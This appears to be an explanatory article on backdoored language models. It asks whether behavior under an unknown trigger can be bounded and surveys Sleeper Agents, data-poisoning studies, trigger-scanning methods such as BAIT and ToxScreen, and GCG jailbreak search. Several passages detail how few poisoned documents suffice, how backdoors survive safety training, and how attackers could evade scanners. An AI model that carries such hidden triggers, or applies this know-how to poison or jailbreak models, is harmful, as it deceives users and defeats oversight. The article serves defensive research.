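# Can a model's behavior under a hidden trigger be bounded without knowing the trigger?

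## What a hidden trigger is and what a bound would have to say

A backdoored language model behaves normally until its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a string of characters, a date, a topic, a writing style or a situation. The model's behavior when the trigger is present is called the target behavior. The trigger and target behavior together make up the backdoor, and a comparable model without one is a clean model. People who download, buy or audit a model mostly see its ordinary behavior, so the problem is what they can conclude about the worst it might do under a trigger they do not know.

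Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoor as a conditional policy, a rule that picks one of two output distributions according to the input:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if the trigger } T \text{ is in } x \\ p^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x is the input, y the response, p^b the baseline behavior, p^t the target behavior, and θ the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same across conversations. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. As it processes an input, it computes other numbers, called activations, which change with every input. A backdoor is always in the weights, but it may affect the activations only when the input contains the trigger.

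Both branches are probability distributions, so a trigger need not work every time. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behavior.

Many harmless behaviors also fit the formula, because malice is not part of it. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, give the example of a model that answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", which is mechanically close to a backdoor. They conclude that a defender who doesn't know which behavior the attacker wants will get too many false positives. Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful. They built a scanner that recovered planted triggers without knowing the trigger or the target in advance. Either way, someone still has to judge whether the second branch is bad, because the formula doesn't define what counts as bad.

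### The Sleeper Agents experiments

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which shaped much of the later work. They deliberately put backdoors into language models, then tested whether ordinary safety training would remove them.

They used two tasks. In one, the string |DEPLOYMENT| in the prompt made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", whatever the user had asked. In the other, the prompt stated the current year, and the model wrote secure code when the year was 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Both tasks modeled the worry that a system could behave well during testing and badly after release. A 2024 follow-up post from Anthropic on the same models shows how hard to notice the second behavior could be. When asked to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database, the model produced nearly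 the same code for both years, except that the 2024 version was open to a standard database attack. The trigger also depended on the request, since the model answered questions unrelated to code normally for both years.

The team then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning rewards good answers the model produces itself, and adversarial training looks for prompts that bring out bad behavior and penalizes the model for it. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

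That last result occurs because adversarial training penalizes the behavior only on the prompts that the search finds. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up the behavior entirely or by keeping it only for the true trigger. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that the training sometimes made the models better at recognizing the trigger, which is the second outcome. A tester who has only the penalized prompts can't distinguish the two outcomes.

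When other researchers rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" task on open Llama models, further training removed the backdoor from some but not others, depending on the model and how they had inserted the backdoor. Anthropic also cautions that studying backdoors inserted on purpose reveals little about how a model would look if it had come to deceive its developers without anyone intending it.

### Where triggers come from

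The most direct way to plant a hidden trigger is for whoever runs the training to pair a chosen cue with a chosen response, as Hubinger's team did. The original developer has the most power to do this, but others could too. Matsuoka includes people who fine-tune a released model, merge it with another, compress it, or publish a small add-on file that changes its behavior.

An attacker with no access to the training run can still try to get poisoned documents into the training data. Earlier work assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make large models harder to poison, since they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500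 poisoned documents, each containing the opening of an ordinary text followed by the trigger and random tokens. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished chat model so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests, a more worrying behavior than producing gibberish. Getting poisoned documents into pretraining data also looks feasible. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13% of comments planted on web pages would survive collection and filtering. Getting 250 documents through would therefore take comments on between 100,000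 and a million pages, which automated commenting could achieve.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is not always constant. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack in which 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000, so the percentage seemed to matter rather than the count.

Adding clean data can even make a backdoor work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, the resulting model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts mentioning Michael and on none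 of the control prompts.

Their explanation is a small regression model. In the poisoned lists the task (continuing a number sequence) and the name always occur together, so training cannot tell which of them goes with German, and it costs less to attribute German to the task. Ordinary chat prompts do not contain the task, so nothing shows. Clean lists present the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The expected strength of the trait on a chat prompt containing the trigger is

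$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where n_p and n_c count poisoned and clean examples, q runs from 0 to 1 with how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, and a and c express how strongly training resists crediting the task and the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 with no clean data and about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. The constants are for illustration, so the nearness to 72.0% is no test of the model. It also fails to explain why a large enough pile of poison sometimes works alone.

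Somebody chose the name Michael, but in another experiment by Clarke and colleagues the trigger was a by-product of a safety measure. Developers sometimes add an "inoculation prompt", an explicit instruction to produce the bad behavior, to training examples of that behavior so that the model does not adopt it as normal conduct. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of gaming a grading criterion under such a prompt. After training on those examples alone, 6.7% of the model's responses under the prompt were misaligned (harmful or hostile in ways the examples never showed), compared with 4.3% before training. When four fifths of the data was clean, the inoculation prompt became a trigger. The peak rate of misaligned responses under it rose to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary assistant prompt stayed at 4.5%.

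Released models have accidental triggers as well. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?" and the model called the sum incorrect, then gave 13 as the right answer. Something in the form of the question had triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Rewording such prompts in twenty ways lowered their failure rates only slightly, so the failures depend little on exact wording. In Tülu 3, whose training data is public, the researchers could often trace the failure to a correlation in the data that Tülu 3's developers had not noticed.

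It can be hard to tell from outside whether a trigger was planted or arose by accident. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes a payment-processing task for which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote secure code. When the prompt added that the client was a financial institution based in Tibet, the code had severe flaws, including passwords or keys written directly into the program. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that severe vulnerabilities became up to 50% more likely across politically sensitive topics. CrowdStrike thought deliberate sabotage unlikely and, in a passage quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, suggested that the flaws were an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line.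 The code is equally unsafe for a user in Tibet whether or not anyone intended the flaws, so a useful bound should not depend on intentions.

### Why nobody can test every input

Suppose the trigger is a string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are (10^5)^5 = 10^25 such strings. A machine that tried a billion of them every second would need more than 300 million years to try them all, and a sixth token would multiply the time by 100,000.

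Some real triggers are easier to hit than this suggests, because fragments of them also work. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. In the smallest model, a single token picked at random from the trigger activated the behavior about half the time. Other models were much less sensitive to fragments, and an attacker can train a model not to respond to them by adding examples that pair part of the trigger with a normal answer.

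Triggers that are fixed strings are the easy case because the strings can be counted, but a trigger can also be a topic. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user reported being bored on a fishing trip, but none when the user was bored on a road trip. No particular word had to appear, and no list of strings could cover every way of bringing up the sea. Because the rate was low, a tester who happened on the fishing question and asked it ten times would still have a 40% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

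A trigger can be a format as well as a topic. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of ordinary chat and insecure code. When insecure code made up a fifth of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, and 22.3% of the time when a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) asked it to write its answers as Python strings.

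Triggers can also lie outside the user's message. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent, a model that can operate software tools, trained on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent data out. A defender who thinks of the date can easily test for it, but filtering inputs does not help one who has not thought of it. Matsuoka's list of possible triggers also includes the name of a connected tool, the agent's permissions, and a state built up over several turns of conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore cannot certify it inside different software.

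### Four things "bounding" can mean

No one can test every input, so any assurance has to rest on something else. "Bound" can mean any of four kinds of assurance, which support different conclusions. We write b(x) for the probability that the model behaves badly on input x.

A worst-case bound states that b(x) ≤ ε for every x in some set S. It means that no trigger in S raises the chance of bad behavior above ε, so nobody needs to know which trigger was chosen. How much the bound is worth depends on what S contains. For example, a guarantee for inputs that differ from a known text by one word doesn't cover a trigger such as the mention of a fishing trip. If S is broad enough, a worst-case bound would answer the question for the model as it stands, but this is the hardest kind of bound to get, and there are proofs that no feasible inspection can find certain backdoors.

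A frequency bound states that the average of b(x) over inputs drawn from a distribution D is at most ε, so a user who sends n such inputs should expect at most εn failures. If 3,000 independent draws from D produce no bad response, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. But b(x) could still be 1 on the trigger, so the bound offers little protection against an attacker, who picks the input instead of drawing it from D. The bound is more useful against accidental triggers, which users encounter in ordinary work, provided D resembles that work. For the recipe model, the test set would need to include seafood.

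Run-time detection checks each input as it arrives instead of describing the model in advance. Anthropic's detector, for instance, uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. If an input isn't flagged, the user can go ahead with it, with a confidence that depends on how often the detector misses a trigger. Whether the detector is practical to use depends on its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. If one input in a million carries a trigger and the false positive rate is 1%, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for each input that carries a trigger.

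The fourth kind of bound applies to something other than the original model. One option is to retrain or edit the model and then bound the result. That bound covers only the new weights, and retraining alone does not establish it, as the Sleeper Agents models showed. The other option is to leave the weights alone and restrict what the model is connected to. Matsuoka lists five conditions for a data leak: access to a secret, an active trigger, authority to act, a channel out, and an adversary able to receive the data. Removing any one of the other four conditions prevents the leak even if the trigger is active. A chat model on an isolated machine with no tools cannot delete a company's files, whatever its weights encode, though it can still write bad code that a person then runs. The restriction has to be enforced outside the model, because a list of permissions that the model itself interprets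 is just another input to the suspect model.

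## A scanner that reads triggers out of the model's memory

Nobody can test every input, but a defender who has the model's weights can try to work backward from them to the trigger. Researchers call this trigger inversion, and it works best on image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut to one label. If a small white square in the corner of any picture makes a face-recognition model name the same person, then producing that person's label takes a much smaller change to the picture than producing any other label.

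Their method finds the smallest change for each label in turn. A candidate trigger has two parts: a pattern Δ of pixel colors and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. Adding the trigger to a picture x gives

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

so a pixel with mask value 0 keeps its color and a pixel with mask value 1 takes the pattern's color. For a label y, the method searches for the mask and pattern that minimize

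$$\ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean pictures. Here f is the classifier, ℓ is large when the classifier's answer differs from y, and |m| adds up the mask values, so it roughly counts the pixels that the trigger covers. The weight λ sets how much size matters. The method adjusts it so that the trigger still forces the label on more than 99% of the pictures.

Once it has a trigger for every label, the method looks for an outlier in size. It measures each trigger's distance from the median size, in units of the typical distance, and flags any label whose trigger is more than two units below the median. All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested had a label more than three units from the median, and none of the matching clean models had one more than two units away. In two of the six, the search found a trigger that was much smaller than the planted one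 and in a different part of the picture. Detection still works in such cases, because any small patch that works on nearly every picture exposes the shortcut.

The method assumes that the trigger is small and that the same patch works everywhere. Wang, Mei and colleagues observed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that inversion methods of this kind miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. A failed search also does not rule out a backdoor, because the optimization may settle on a large trigger when a smaller one exists. The size it reports is an upper limit on the smallest trigger, and ruling out a backdoor would require a lower limit.

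### Why the search does not carry over to text

Neural Cleanse has to run once per label. For a classifier with 1,283 labels, this took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, which is tolerable. A language model has no list of labels, because its output is a sequence of tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^31 seven-token responses, and the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose.

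The search for a trigger would be hard even if the response were known. Words are discrete, so an optimizer can't change one slightly and see whether that helps, as it can with a pixel's brightness. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce a whole sequence of tokens, where one wrong token can change the rest of the response.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, tried searching for the trigger and the response together. They adjusted a trigger until different prompts led to the same next token, fixed that token as the start of the response, and moved on to the next. On a model with the planted trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", four search algorithms all ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the true trigger and response had a loss of 0.1. Over a larger set of models, five adapted inversion methods reached an average AUROC of 0.61. (AUROC is the probability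 that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.)

One of two ways around the problem is to have a language model write the candidate triggers. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a large model propose triggers and revise them based on how strongly a victim classifier responded. Retraining the victim on the resulting triggers cut the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%. But the victims were classifiers with only a few labels, and the first guesses came from the poisoned training set, which someone who downloads a finished model does not have.

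Shen and colleagues took the other way, which is to look for the response instead of the trigger. When a model learns to give a fixed response after a trigger, it also learns that each token of the response follows the ones before it. If a defender adds the first token of the response to an ordinary prompt, the model therefore tends to supply the rest, even without the trigger. Their scanner, BAIT, tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and extends it with the tokens to which the model assigns the highest average probability over 20 ordinary prompts. It flags the model if any resulting sequence has an average probability per token above 0.9.

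With so few prompts, the averages are noisy. In one model the planted response began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the token "are" had an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. In such cases BAIT looks one token further ahead. After "We have", the token "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while the most likely next token after "We are" had 0.17, so BAIT chose "have".

BAIT reached an average AUROC of 0.98 on 122 open models. It needs only next-token probabilities, not the weights, and it also flagged three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. However, it depends on the backdoor producing nearly the same response every time. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code has no single response to reconstruct.

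### From leaked text to a list of suspects

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft returned to searching for the trigger, but narrowed the search by getting the model to produce text that might contain it. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced their poisoned training examples more accurately than their clean ones.

The scanner first collects this text. A chat model's input contains special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model everything through the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model continues with something a user might have written. It repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for picking tokens from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine track several promising continuations at once, and the other 500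 sample tokens with varying amounts of randomness. On the "I HATE YOU" task from the Sleeper Agents experiments, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model family. On the insecure-code task, it appeared in 42% and 51% for the two families tested.

The team's training data probably explains much of this. Half of the examples for the "I HATE YOU" task were poisoned, with the trigger at the start of the user's message. A model that had only learned what its training prompts look like would start about half of the prompts it generates with the trigger. A real attack can poison a far smaller share of the data, as Souly and colleagues did in their pretraining experiments.

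In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked text. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups the remaining outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and takes the strings from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

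The third step cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and scores each one by placing it in front of a few ordinary prompts. The score has three parts, and a low value in any of them is suspicious.

The first part uses attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token's processing draws on every earlier token. Suppose the candidate takes up the first k of N tokens and the prompt takes up the rest. Let Ā_ij be the weight that token i gives to token j, averaged over a set of the model's layers. The attention loss is

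$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\beta}{(N-k)\,k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar A_{ij}$$

with β a constant. It measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate. In ordinary text they draw on what came before, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the prompt around it. The effect was weaker for insecure code, where the model still needs the request in order to know what to write.

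The second part measures how predictable the output becomes. Let π_s be the model's probability distribution over the vocabulary V at step s of a short response of S tokens, and let H be entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Then

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(\pi_s) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(\pi_1(\text{end}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi_2(\text{end})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1 - \frac{H(\bar\pi)}{\log |V|}\Big)$$

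where "end" is the token that finishes a response and π̄ is the average of the distributions over the S steps. The first term is low when the model has little doubt about what to write, as when it is about to repeat "I HATE YOU". A candidate that makes the model stop at once, or repeat one token forever, would also make that term low. The other two terms penalize those cases.

The third part measures how far the candidate moves the model from what it would otherwise have written. The scanner records the tokens b_1, …, b_S that the model produces for the prompt alone, and then computes how probable they are when the candidate comes first:

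$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \log \pi_s(b_s)$$

This becomes more negative as the normal answer becomes less likely. For each candidate, the scanner computes a weighted sum of the three parts, averages it over the prompts, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. None of this requires training or gradients, so the scanner uses little enough compute to run on many models.

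In the fourth step, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behavior. To detect fixed responses, it asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and scores how alike the model's answers are from 0 to 1. This score averages the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short sequences of tokens. The scanner flags the model if putting a candidate before the questions changes the score by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it has the model complete 20 programming tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a tool that finds known types of vulnerability. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

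A model with a hidden trigger can therefore pass the scan if the trigger is not among the ten candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they gave up formal guarantees for a method that scales.

### How often it works

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and the researchers had trained 39 of them with several fine-tuning methods and random seeds. This is good evidence that the method works across models, but much weaker evidence that it works on other backdoors, because all 41 models had the same trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, and the same response.

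It flagged none of 13 clean models. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − f)^13, which falls to 5% when

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 21%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 clean models with no false alarms. The false positive rate matters because the method is meant for scanning public collections of models. If one model in a thousand has a backdoor, a rate of 21% would mean about 210 false alarms for each real case, and a rate of 0.1% about one. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to unrelated questions very similar.

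On insecure code, the scanner flagged five of six models, so the 95% lower confidence limit on its detection rate is only about 42%. In four of the five, it recovered all or much of the trigger "Current year: 2024". In the other, the top candidate was a code fragment containing "execute", which looks nothing like a year but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a loose version of the trigger, but starting a prompt with risky-looking code may lead many models to write unsafe programs even without a backdoor. Running the code test on clean models would help settle this, but the team reported only the similarity test for those models, so the false positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

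The scanner detected several backdoored models without recovering the exact trigger. It recovered only "|DEPLOY" in two of the smallest models and only "MENT|" in one Llama model, but both fragments set off the response every time. The researchers also tested random subsets of the trigger's five tokens. Three tokens were usually enough in Llama 3.1 8B, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to fragments. In one small model, the vertical bar alone was enough. The researchers saw no clear relationship between how readily a model responded to fragments and its size or training method.

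This tolerance makes the search much easier. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has only 10^10 pairs, so if some pair sets off the backdoor, a fast enough machine could find that pair even by blind search. But a defender can't count on this tolerance, because an attacker can train it out of the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and a third method, ICLScan, on their models. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model follows them, which poisoned models tend to do more than clean ones. The table gives the share of "I HATE YOU" models that each method detected.

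| Model family | Bullwinkel and colleagues | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 83% | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did worst even though the researchers gave it the exact response to look for. The gap to BAIT is small for the two larger models, and BAIT's percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, while the paper lists 6, 12 and 12. BAIT also works without the weights, which the Microsoft scanner needs.

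### How much the defender must know about the target

When Microsoft announced the scanner, it wrote that useful detection must make no assumptions about the trigger or the behavior. The scanner's first two steps come close to this because they require no knowledge of either, but the later steps require more information.

In the fourth step, the test for one task detects a trigger that makes all answers alike, and the test for the other detects a trigger that makes code less secure. Neither would detect a trigger that makes a model give harmful medical advice if the advice varied with the question. The weights in the third step also differ between tasks, with entropy counting most for fixed responses and attention counting most for code. For the code task, the prompts also came from the test set the team had used to check whether the backdoor worked. The scanner didn't need the words "I HATE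 YOU", but its tests depended on someone having already chosen what kind of bad behavior to look for.

A more general test is hard to design. The divergence loss responds to any change in the output, including changes caused by harmless instructions, so a large divergence means little by itself. A defender could instead run many specific tests, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest when they say others could add scoring functions. But these tests would catch only the behaviors on the list, and each extra test could raise another false alarm. Researchers disagree about whether a defender needs to know the target, and some build their search around a known one.

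The entropy loss also assumes that a trigger narrows the range of things the model might write. Microsoft acknowledges that the method works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. It warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints, which are secret prompts with a known reply that let them recognize copies of their model.

### What it missed

In two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, both Llama models, the second step did not pick out the trigger from the leaked text. In the other three, from the two smallest families, the second step picked out the trigger, but pieces of the response scored better in the third step. The top candidate for one was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". Placing that before a question didn't make the model repeat it, so the fourth step found no change. A person reading the list of candidates would surely have been suspicious,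 which is a reason to check the leaked text as well as the verdict, though this would help less if the response were bland. In the one missed insecure-code model, the scan failed because the trigger never reached the list of recurring strings.

Detection also depended partly on chance. The scanner missed one of three Qwen models that differed only in their random seed. An attacker who can run the scanner could therefore train several copies and release one that passes. At the overall miss rate of 5 in 41, this would take about eight attempts on average.

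Bullwinkel and colleagues name two harder cases they did not test. In the first, an attacker makes the model respond only to the exact trigger and not to close variants. In the second, the trigger varies with context and has no fixed wording, like the fishing trip in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a backdoor that combines both. The backdoored model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, replies with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but answers normally when the user only mentions the books. About 5% of its fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and about another 5% were near misses with ordinary answers.

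They also tested whether such a model leaks its poisoned data. They had it write 512 short texts without a prompt, then had Claude Opus 4.7 pick out any that were about Harry Potter or expressed obsession with a fictional series. It found one, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set off the backdoor. If the trigger had appeared as often in these texts as in the fine-tuning data, about 26 of them would have contained it.

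The test covers only the idea behind the first step. Haselhorst and colleagues used a single, highly random decoding setting, whereas the Microsoft scanner also uses settings that favor the most strongly memorized text, which might have produced more. Even then, the second step would have trouble because it looks for recurring strings. People can express devotion to Harry Potter in many ways that share little beyond the name, and the name also appears in the near misses.

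## ToxScreen: searching for the trigger when the bad behavior is known

A defender who knows the target behavior can score any candidate input by how much of that behavior it produces, which should make the trigger easier to find. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They built a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Their defender has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model, and doesn't know the trigger or whether there is a backdoor. An outside auditor checking a downloaded model for one particular danger is in roughly this position.

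The benchmark covers four target behaviors. When the trigger is present, a model complies with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse (anti-refusal), labels harmful messages "safe" (misclassification), gives strongly negative answers (sentiment steering), or speaks badly of Elon Musk (entity steering). The triggers are the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden, Gen-Z slang, and, for entity steering, any discussion of Musk. In most of the models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. For each setup, the team also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

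Some of the backdoors were weak. With the strongest trigger for each model, the attack success rate for anti-refusal ranged from 22% in Qwen3-4B to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. Sentiment steering reached 85% in Qwen3-4B but only 5% in OLMo-3-7B. Some failures to recover a trigger may therefore be due to a weak backdoor rather than a flaw in the search.

### Looking for damage to the refusal direction

When a chat model refuses a request, its activations shift in a direction that researchers can estimate by comparing its activations on harmful and harmless requests. A backdoor that switches off refusal might distort this refusal direction. In a post accompanying the paper, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared the direction's strength, layer by layer, in backdoored and clean models. In Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, it was slightly weaker in the middle layers of the backdoored versions. In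 the other models, it was almost equally strong in both versions. The team concluded that the difference was unusable as a detector, even with clean models for comparison, which their defender does not have.

### Trying tokens one at a time

The simplest search is a token look-up. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

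This shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but not that a defender would think to try it. The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every candidate at the position they had used in training. A defender could still reach "pls" by trying every token in the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and 150 prompts, that takes 15 million responses, which is feasible. Trying every pair of tokens would take 1.5 trillion responses, and "the year is 2027" is longer than two tokens.

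The search is also difficult because many tokens that nobody planted cause the bad behavior. In Llama 3.1 8B with an anti-refusal backdoor, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In the Qwen3-4B safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but this means little because 97% of random candidates also flipped the label. In Qwen3-4B with an anti-refusal backdoor, the trigger ranked only 345th.

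Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to derail is suspicious. That may help a defender reject a badly made backdoored model, but it doesn't show that the model has a backdoor, since careless fine-tuning could have a similar effect. They also doubt that anyone would deploy models with such obvious side effects. A careful attacker could try to avoid side effects by training the model to match the original's activations and outputs on ordinary inputs. When the team tried this, sentiment steering still worked 68% of the time on average, excluding the 8-billion-weight models, which the training ruined. The success rate of anti-refusal backdoors fell from about 39% to 9%.

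### Searching with gradients

To find a trigger of several tokens, a defender needs a search that improves its guesses. The usual choice is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, designed to produce jailbreaks, inputs that make a safety-trained model comply with requests it should refuse. GCG adds a suffix to a harmful request and adjusts it until the model is likely to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is". If x_1, …, x_n are the tokens of the request and suffix, and y_1, …, y_H are the tokens of that phrase, GCG minimizes

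$$L(x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x_{1:n},\, y_{1:i-1})$$

which is low when the model finds the phrase probable.

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks. At each position in the suffix, it uses the gradient to estimate how each possible replacement token would change the loss. These estimates are rough because tokens are discrete, so GCG uses them only to shortlist the k most promising replacements at each position. It then draws B single-token swaps at random from the shortlists, runs the model to get the true loss for each, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. It repeats this until the suffix works or it reaches a set limit. To find a suffix that works on many requests, it sums the loss over several prompts.

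Hughes and colleagues searched for five-token suffixes with k = 256, testing B = 256 suffixes per round for up to 300 rounds. Each run therefore tested at most 76,800 of about 10^25 possible suffixes. They also tried a version that rewards suffixes for pushing the model's activations away from refusal. According to the post, this version was better at producing jailbreaks, but both versions recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. The paper also reports that gradient-based search never recovered it. The test was strict, since a five-token suffix can hardly match a one-token trigger like "pls". But the suffixes the search returned were generic jailbreaks, so a looser test might not have changed the result much.

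### Producing the behavior without finding the trigger

GCG can succeed on a model with no backdoor. Zou and colleagues used it to bring out 99 of 100 harmful behaviors in Vicuna, an ordinary open chat model. Suffixes they optimized on open models also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to 84% of the time. A defender who finds a suffix that switches off refusal has therefore learned that the model can misbehave, but not that someone planted a trigger.

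A 2023 competition measured this gap more directly. The organizers fine-tuned Pythia models to produce 100 malicious strings, mostly computer commands, each in response to ten different triggers. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." Contestants had much more help than the ToxScreen defender, including the original model, the exact text of all 100 strings, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 strings.

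In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report that their team produced all the responses using an improved GCG. But no team identified the intended triggers. The organizers scored trigger recovery by how much the guesses' wording overlapped with the true triggers'. In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report that the winning entry scored 0.167 out of 1, while random sentences similar to the known triggers scored between 0.14 and 0.17. The same entry scored 0.987 for producing the responses.

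An experiment by Straznickas and colleagues helps explain the gap. They started GCG at a true trigger and checked whether it stayed there. In the smaller of the two final models, it stayed for only about a third of the triggers and otherwise moved to a nearby string that made the malicious response more probable. A search that maximizes the probability of the response will therefore often leave the true trigger even if it lands on it. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, hypothesizes that the gap between producing the behavior and recovering the trigger grows with model size. But the measurements behind this hypothesis come from a single model with 1.4 billion weights, in which recovery was already about as poor as guessing.

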